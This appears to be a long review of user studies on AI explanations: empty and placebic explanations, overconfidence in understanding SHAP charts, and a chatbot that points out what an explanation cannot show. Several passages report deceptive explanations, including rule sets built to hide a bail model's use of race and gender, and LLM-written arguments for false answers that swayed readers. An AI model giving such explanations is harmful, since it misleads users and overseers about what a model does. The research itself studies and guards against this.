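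The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen meaningful boxes or none, and gave significantly lower percentage estimates than those who had seen none. They underestimated the classifier even though they had watched it answer 40 easy questions and could check every answer themselves. Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not give higher estimates than students who had seen none.

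These students did take the explanations at face value in one respect, though. A box on the grass lowers your opinion of a classifier only if you believe the classifier relied on the grass. The students seem to have blamed the classifier instead of doubting the boxes. Nourani and colleagues point out that such boxes could be faithful with a real classifier.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, got more mixed results with old songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten songs, heard a short clip of each, and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read an explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced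 the prediction most. The explanations had plenty of content, but it was unrelated to how the predictions were made.

Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. But the people with explanations reported more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to +2. Spillner and colleagues conclude that people's reported trust didn't match their behavior.

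The evidence for both halves of this contrast is weak. On average, people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in switching. The people with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers. The trust scores come from only 31 people, and both medians were negative, so the people with explanations were just less distrustful.

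Participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but some of its explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. Nobody remarked on this in the written comments, though one person noticed that explanations that each seemed plausible contradicted one another.

### When people can't check the answer

In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations have little effect on trust when people can judge the answers directly, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, and that they matter more when people can't. They chose three tasks that would be hard for lay people: judging someone's risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, and whether water was safe to drink. The 162 participants each made eight judgements, saw a system's prediction and could then change their minds. The system was a random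 classifier, and the researchers chose cases so that it was wrong half the time.

Some participants also saw an explanation. For a prediction of low stroke risk, one explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values on "the most influential features" were also at low risk. But the classifier was guessing, so no features influenced its predictions. The researchers had found similar cases in the data and used them to justify whatever the classifier guessed.

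When people disagreed with the system, the odds that they would switch to its answer were 2.18 times as high if they saw an explanation. Someone who would switch half the time without an explanation would switch about 69% of the time with one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to very large. People who saw explanations also felt more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. People who had doubted their first answer switched much more often than people who had been sure of it. The researchers expected explanations to affect the doubters more, but found no significant evidence of this.

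The explanations were misleading, but unlike "because I have to make copies", they contained information. If 86% of similar people are at low risk, that is a fairly good reason to think this person is too, even if the system never used that figure. Some participants may have responded sensibly to the figure, and the experiment doesn't separate them from those who were just impressed that there was an explanation. The experiment also included no easy tasks and no faithful explanations. Its results fit the idea that people rely on explanations when they can't check the answer, but it doesn't compare this with situations where they can.

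Sometimes people can't check the explanation either. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed participants videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made the same moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced its next move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the system's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. They determined the robot's moves, but the participants did not know what the numbers were. The participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 53 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming.

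The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many took the numbers as a sign of an underlying method, and some who couldn't yet interpret them thought they could use them later to find faults. Even with labels, the numbers would not have shown why the system preferred one move to another. The online workers ranked the three robots about equally for intelligence, but some were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One wrote of the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

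The announcements are closer to a placebic explanation, since anyone watching can already see that the robot is turning right. The students clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons. The online workers showed no significant preference between reasons and announcements when they ranked the robots for understandability, intelligence, how much confidence they inspired, or whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Some liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot's actions matched its plan. Ehsan and colleagues asked only for rankings and had no silent robot, so we don't know whether the numbers or announcements improved people's opinions of the robots.

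### Why the results differ

Langer and colleagues' account suggests that people will read an explanation properly when the stakes are high enough. None of the AI experiments tested this, because participants had at most a small bonus to lose. Eiband and colleagues proposed studying medical decisions next.

The comparison with the photocopier could also mislead us about how people treat AI explanations. At the copier, people who agreed to a large favour had to wait, so they had a reason to listen before saying yes. With AI advice, agreeing is usually quicker than checking. A loan officer who accepts "did not meet our lending criteria" finishes the file sooner, and if the model was wrong, the applicant suffers most of the harm. Raising the stakes for the applicant may therefore do little to make the officer read more carefully.

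It may also matter whether people think they are dealing with a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people believed a human, rather than a machine, had given them. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked whether comment moderators were biased. But empty explanations from a machine can still influence people. Pias and colleagues found that they made people agree with an AI classifier considerably more often than no explanation did.

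It also seems to matter how easily people can see that an explanation is empty. Everyone knows what a dog looks like, so a box over a patch of grass is obviously a poor reason to call something a dog. "This move is the most advantageous" is true, relevant and grammatical, and readers have to realise that it would fit any recommended move to see that it is empty. People shown the Q-values couldn't tell whether the numbers were meaningless or just too hard for them to understand, and many assumed they were too hard. But Nourani and colleagues also asked their participants to rate the boxes on every photograph, which made them pay attention, and the answers were easy to check. Any of these differences could explain why those participants became more critical when Eiband and colleagues' participants did not.

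The results also depend on which kind of acceptance the researchers measured. People given empty explanations reported more trust in the diet app, but they were not more satisfied in the chess or Social Security experiments. In the Eurovision experiment, they reported more trust but did not follow the advice more often. Tests of learning gave more consistent results. In both of Shymanski and colleagues' experiments, people who read empty explanations did no better on the test than people who read none, and on average slightly worse. Neither experiment's survey found a significant difference between empty and useful explanations, so a company that relied on the survey would have had no reason to write useful ones.

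## Feeling that one understands a model, and being tested on it

A survey can also mislead a company because people misjudge how much they understand. Most people would say they know how a zipper works, but many can't explain how the slider locks the teeth together. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people have the same illusion about AI models that come with explanations.

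### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises how they tested it. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how it works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

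People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This makes it less likely that their ratings fell simply because any quiz makes people more modest, since a quiz on national capitals should then have lowered ratings just as much.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Chromik and colleagues summarise and which could all apply to a loan officer using the bank's model:

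- People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. An officer who has just looked at a screen of SHAP scores may think she could reproduce the pattern without it.
- People who can name the parts of a system assume that they know how it works. She may know that the model uses income, loan length and credit history without knowing how it combines them.
- People don't know what a complete explanation would contain. It is easy to tell whether you know the capital of Peru, but there is no obvious point at which you have finished explaining a model.
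- People get little practice at explaining complicated things. They hear plenty of explanations, but that doesn't mean they could give one.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a more charitable account, in which people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, partly because we use the same words for both. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. A loan officer who says she understands the model may mean that she knows what to do with its estimates, and she may be right. If so, her rating would fall after she tried to explain the model because she had realised that the question was about its mechanism. Researchers can reduce this confusion by telling people what each point on the scale means.

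The wording of an explanation also affects how people judge it. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman studied explanations that account for a property by naming a category. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because she is "subprime". If that only means that lenders expect her to default, the explanation is empty. Participants rated category explanations as less comprehensive and less natural when the label was not in common use, whether or not the explanation contained any real information, and even when the label was just a name for the thing it was supposed to explain. The bank's applicants would probably be happier with "subprime" than with an equally empty word the bank had made up. The experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that a placebic explanation may work partly because its vocabulary is familiar.

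### Loan predictions, rated up to five times

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a real model. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary lending website. The model estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history, gender and number of dependants. It was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody could follow it by reading the trees.

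Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimates. Red shading marked the facts that raised a borrower's risk above the average of 32%, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed its SHAP score. Participants could also load other requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a researcher present, and 107 online workers with university degrees took part on their own. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, a 4 meant they understood the facts' relative importance, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the facts interacted.

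The online workers first spent about five minutes with the predictions alone. Both groups then had up to ten minutes with the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, and answered eight test questions. Finally, they saw how many they had got right, along with the model's answers and the SHAP scores for each case.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
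|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants chose which of five ranges, such as 61–80%, the model's estimate would fall into. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Someone who guessed would get about 1.87 of the eight questions right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both scores were significantly better than guessing, but by less than one question.

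Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants had the illusion of explanatory depth, because 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations. But the two groups' ratings fell at different stages. In the supervised group, 19 of the 40 people lowered their rating after writing an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. The online group's ratings hardly changed after people wrote their explanations or after they took the test, and fell by a full point only when they saw their results.

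This later drop could just be a response to feedback. A typical online participant had learned that she got two or three questions out of eight right, and almost anyone would lower their rating after that. The drop does suggest that people had overestimated their understanding. But in the original illusion, people notice this when they try to explain something, whereas most of the online group noticed only after learning their scores.

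The test also required more knowledge than many participants had claimed. Someone who gave herself a 4 claimed only to know which facts mattered more than others. She could be right about that and still put an estimate of 68% in the 41–60% range. The online group's answers were off by 1.22 ranges on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so people had learned something that the count of right answers does not fully reflect.

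We also don't know how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations. The online workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations raised this by only 0.42. Some of that increase may have come from spending more time with the model. Chromik and colleagues would have needed a group that took the test without ever seeing explanations to find out whether explanations made people overestimate their understanding more.

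The supervised group may have lowered their ratings after writing because they put in more effort, spending 10.9 minutes on their explanations compared with 6.7 for the online group. But the two groups were also made up of different people, and it is harder to claim that you understand something after a researcher has watched you struggle to explain it.

Six supervised participants thought aloud while they explored the table, which gives some idea of where their understanding went wrong. They could read the scores for a single borrower but had trouble working out what was true of borrowers in general. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of the other facts, then found a borrower who contradicted this. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that another fact, such as gender, had also contributed.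 When the effect of having more dependants didn't go steadily up or down, some participants called the model illogical. A SHAP score includes a share of a fact's combined effects with other facts, so the same fact can have different scores for different borrowers, and the table did not show why.

### Data scientists and their charts

Most of these participants knew little about AI, but a 2020 study tested professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into the task.

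Six participants used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves together show the whole model. The other five used SHAP charts of a model that is harder to read. Everyone had a printed tutorial and could explore the data freely. They then answered ten questions, six of which were about the problems.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
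| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours split into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, perhaps out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Most of the successes came from the last two problems, which people could notice without spotting anything odd in a chart. The other four were faults in the data, and participants found just one of them on average. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

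The 5.6 refers to the charts, not the model, so it contradicts the low number of problems found less directly than it seems to. One participant noticed that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on predicted income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant had read the chart correctly, and the chart was faithful to the model, which had learned that 38-year-olds earn more. But the participant mistakenly treated the chart as a reason to believe something odd about the world, when it was evidence of a fault in the data.

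Kaur and colleagues describe this as taking the charts at face value. Some participants also trusted the tools because they were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two participants instead made little use of the tools, one of them after realising that he or she did not know how SHAP calculated its scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. If people only care that there is a chart, the rearranged names should make no difference.

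People with rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the additive model. But the researchers found no significant difference in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how well they thought they understood the charts, or how ready they thought the model was for use. Few people in either group mentioned being suspicious of the data, the model or the tools.

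A participant who sees nonsense at the top of a chart can't tell whether the model or the chart is at fault, so it makes some sense to blame the model, as Nourani and colleagues' students did when they saw boxes on the grass around a dog. It makes less sense to lose confidence in the model and still be as willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness highly, many of them from intuition or past experience without looking closely at the explanations. They were also not going to deploy anything, so a high rating had no consequences for them. And with about 100 people in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller drop in willingness.

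The survey also asked people what the scores on the charts represented. Fewer than 6% could describe them accurately for any of the three types of chart, and about half gave answers that showed no understanding. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions.

But people who felt that they understood the charts tended to do better on four multiple-choice questions about them (a correlation of .49). This is stronger than the correlations between ratings and accuracy in Baer and colleagues' experiment, which were mostly near zero unless the heatmaps were fully correct. The difference may come from what the questions tested. One of Kaur and colleagues' questions was which feature came third in importance according to the explanation, and people can answer that by counting down a list without knowing what the scores mean.

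### Whether experience helps

Survey participants with more machine learning experience read the charts better, had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and were less willing to deploy the model. These results were exploratory, and experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−.17) and in the model (−.27), accounting for about 3% and 7% of the variation. The jump in income around age 38 worried one participant with two months of experience, while another with four years of experience saw no warning signs even in the rearranged charts.

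In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, and included the control group that the 2020 study lacked. People with standard explanation charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without any, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. In exploratory analyses, more experienced practitioners were no less affected, and accurate answers tended to come from people who were more sceptical and less confident.

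Kaur and colleagues think the charts led people to settle for an answer that was good enough. They give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and we want to know what change would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not reverse it, because the passenger travelled first class. But someone who has a chart showing that survival falls with age can easily accept that answer without considering the passenger's class.

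Settling for such an answer can be reasonable. Losing 17% in accuracy to save 80% of the time may be worthwhile for a first look at a model, though not for a final check before a bank starts using it. But practitioners need to know they are giving up accuracy for speed, and they won't if they think the chart has answered the question.

### Conclusions the explanation does not support

In the *Titanic* example, the chart is correct but doesn't contain the answer. People often seem to make the mistake of reading an answer into an explanation that doesn't contain it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 British online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used two models simple enough to read directly, so that any mistakes would come from the readers and not from an inaccurate explanation. The models used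 facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease.

Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each feature was overall, a map of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each one, participants judged one statement that the explanation gave enough information to assess and one that it did not. For example, one counterfactual gave a lower glucose level and BMI that would have put a person at low risk. Participants judged whether glucose and BMI were the most influential factors in that person's result. The right answer was that they could not infer this, because a counterfactual doesn't show how much each factor counted.

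When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants were right about the map, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. When it didn't, they did best on the counterfactual, where only 39% were right. A person choosing at random between "true", "false" and "cannot infer" would be right a third of the time. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to half the questions, but people chose it less than a quarter of the time.

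People who made these mistakes were sometimes more confident than people who didn't. The difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual. A researcher who relied on people's confidence would therefore have missed the misreadings, and might have taken them for correct readings.

Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more likely to mislead people, but the evidence for this is weaker. People misread the map and the bar chart significantly more often than the counterfactual, which was harder to understand, but not significantly more often than the model itself, which was the hardest. The study had only four explanations, each with its own statements, so the pattern may reflect the particular questions more than a general effect of easy explanations.

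Another limitation of the study is that "cannot infer" is a strict standard, and some of the wrong answers might have been decent guesses. If a counterfactual mentions glucose, for example, glucose probably matters a good deal to the model. The experiment shows that people don't separate what an explanation establishes from what it only makes likely, but it doesn't show how often they would form false beliefs about the model. People may also have assumed that a statement had an answer because they were asked to judge it.

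### A chatbot that points out the limits

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked at how people reach such conclusions and tried to correct them. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a list of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

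Participants mostly understood what each explanation showed. When the interviewer asked about something an explanation didn't show, they rarely noticed, and answered from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four took a negative SHAP score to mean that the feature should change in a particular direction. All nine thought that the ICE curves showed how important each feature was, usually because a steep curve looked important.

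A simple model shows why a steep curve can mislead. Suppose a bank's model adds up the effects of its features, and each extra £1,000 of income lowers the estimated risk by half a percentage point. If SHAP averages over all applicants, the score for income is

−0.5 × (applicant's income − average income) / £1,000

If the average income is £30,000, an applicant who earns £50,000 gets a score of −10, while one who earns £30,000 gets 0. The ICE curve has the same slope for both. It correctly shows that a raise would help the second applicant, but her current income did not move her estimate away from the average.

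Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when people need to know how it works internally to see what follows from it. Leakiness therefore depends on the question as well as the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a raise would help can read the ICE curve without knowing how it was calculated.

Giving participants more explanations did not reliably help. The researchers put all three on one screen, which together contained every answer, but people tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others to fit it. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better. One participant read about SHAP scores and still insisted on reading feature importance from the ICE curves, because nobody had explained why that was a mistake.

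The researchers therefore built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator. It uses a language model to work out what the user wants to know, and checks the question against a written description of what the explanation on the screen can and cannot show. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and shows an explanation that can. Ordinary software calculates the new explanation, so the language model doesn't have to invent any numbers.

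They tested it on 316 online participants, who saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. A third got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could also question a version of the chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but did not offer a different explanation. The rest used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

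| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | SHAP scores | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences in each column were statistically significant. With the full Navigator, people also did about 13 percentage points better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, for both kinds of explanation. This suggests that the chatbot hadn't just made people readier to say "cannot tell", since they should then have done worse on those four. It had given them reason to say it more often: people in the two chatbot groups asked 11 or 12 questions on average, and more than three-quarters of these were ones that the explanation couldn't answer, so they repeatedly heard about its limits.

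Extra time alone also doesn't explain the improvement. People with the full Navigator spent about 16 minutes on the whole study and people with only the explanation spent 10, but the group with the limited chatbot took nearly as long as the Navigator group and did clearly worse. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people learn what one explanation cannot show by comparing it with another that can.

The experiment did not include the ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that people need to hear about the limits, as well as see the right explanation, comes from the nine interviews. The test came straight after practice and asked about the same kinds of information, such as which features mattered most, so we don't know whether people would remember the limits a month later or recognise them in a type of explanation they hadn't practised with. Even straight after practice, people with the full Navigator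 drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

Participants' ratings alone would have shown little of this. The Navigator more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but did not significantly change how easy they found the explanations to understand. People who saw SHAP scores with the limited chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, probably because they had found out what was missing.

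## Wrong explanations and persuasive text from language models

Xuan and colleagues' participants misread explanations that were accurate. People can also read a false explanation correctly and end up wrong about the model, and a company that wants its model approved may have a reason to give them a false explanation.

### A biased model that looked fair

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, wrote misleading explanations to test whether these would lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students most often wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and most often ruled out race and gender.

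Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted it to use. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show some students exactly how it worked. Other students saw one of three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model. All three gave the same prediction as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants. The 41 students, about ten in each group, said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

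| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 88% |

An explanation that leaves out race can match the decisions of a model that uses it, because other facts can predict race. Suppose everyone in one postcode belongs to a certain ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does. A bank that refuses everyone in that group refuses exactly the people who live in that postcode. The explanation "It refuses this postcode" predicts the bank's decisions perfectly but hides the reason for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly in an extreme case like this one, and closely when the other facts predict the forbidden one well enough.

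The students' reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared, which was the right thing to check. They got the wrong answer because Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately used Herman's persuasive strategy, asking what the students wanted to see and then showing it to them.

### When the advice and the explanation don't match

The law students judged a model as a whole. When a model gives advice about a single case, the advice can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be sound or unsound. An explanation is sound here if its statements are true and relevant to the case. Wrong advice can have a sound explanation, as when a model correctly describes a cloudy area on an X-ray but names the wrong disease. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues named the four combinations in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), and researchers have tested them with a range of tasks.

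| Advice | Explanation | Name | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Convincing | Chest X-rays, logic puzzles, fact-checking, headlines, exam problems |
| Right | Unsound | Confusing | Chest X-rays, logic puzzles |
| Wrong | Sound | Misleading | Chest X-rays |
| Wrong | Unsound | Revealing | Chest X-rays, fact-checking, headlines, exam problems |

The bail experiment fits best in the last row, though it used a bad model instead of bad advice. For fact-checking and the exam problems, researchers recorded only whether the answer was right. Placing these tasks in the table requires assuming that right answers mostly came with sound arguments and that an argument for a wrong answer must contain an error.

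In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) studied correct advice paired with unsound explanations. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, along with answers and explanations that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of these had an irrelevant explanation. In one puzzle, students had to find the odd word out. "Flowers" was the right answer because the other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation given was that the other words were all colours.

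When the AI's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate if its explanation was irrelevant than if it was sound. If we picked one score at random from each set, the score with sound explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. The two sets contained different puzzles, though, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Even with irrelevant explanations, the AI's help improved students' answers on average.

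The students' extra mistakes suggest that some of them noticed the explanations were bad and rejected a correct answer because of it. Anyone who believed the explanations would have accepted the AI's answer and got the puzzle right. Cabitza and colleagues instead think the students didn't notice, because their confidence did not fall significantly.

### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

Kayser and colleagues' experiment covers all four combinations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was there. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both.

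Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, and the researchers split the explanations into two halves based on those ratings. "Unsound" here means only that an explanation was in the lower half.

Averaged over all the X-rays, no kind of explanation made a significant difference, because the effects in the four combinations cancelled out:

- When wrong advice had a sound explanation, people agreed with the AI 10.1 percentage points more often with text than with no explanation.
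- When right advice had an unsound explanation, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points more accurate with text than with both.
- Kayser and colleagues pooled the two remaining combinations, where sound explanations came with right advice and unsound ones with wrong advice. People were about 84% accurate with text and heatmap together, 79% with heatmaps, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text.

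One account fits all three results. With heatmaps, people were more likely to agree with the AI when the explanation was good, which helps if good explanations accompany correct advice but hurts otherwise. With text, the quality of the explanation mattered less, and people tended to agree anyway. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap.

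The participants nevertheless liked text best. On average, they ranked heatmaps last, below no explanation, and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were the same AI. The differences in accuracy are modest, and the significance tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the benefit of combining text and heatmaps needs replication.

### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

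A language model learns to write by predicting what people would write next, so its explanations tend to read smoothly whether or not its answer is right. In Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers, in groups of 16, judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, read passages from Wikipedia and explained in a short paragraph why each claim was true or false. It was right on 78% of the claims.

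| Help with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people given ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as people given the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

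Nobody saw ChatGPT's answer without its explanation, so we can't tell how much of this overreliance came from the explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate how strongly they believed each of 20 statements, from 1 to 5. An AI then labelled the statement true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could change their rating. To get explanations for wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because...".

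A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation had a smaller effect, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence that deceptive text is more persuasive, because people had more room to change their ratings after a deceptive explanation. On a 1-to-5 scale, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

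### Arguments for and against

One possible remedy is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. When Si and colleagues did this, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. At these rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

People were more sceptical of ChatGPT's answers with the two-sided explanations, whether or not those answers were right, but they were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. D-prime, which measures that ability, is 0.74 for the one-sided explanations and 0.76 for the two-sided ones when calculated from the averages in the table. It was 0.91 with the Wikipedia passages alone.

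Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about two-sided explanations. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of the trace. A model can also write a justification after it has the answer.

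The participants were 125 high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. The researchers chose difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam so that most people could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

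One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a different model's summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer, and the last group saw reasons for and against it, both written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
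| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers. The study's other figures don't support its conclusion that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, and that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw two-sided arguments, and their d-prime was slightly higher. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing,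 and fewer wrong ones.

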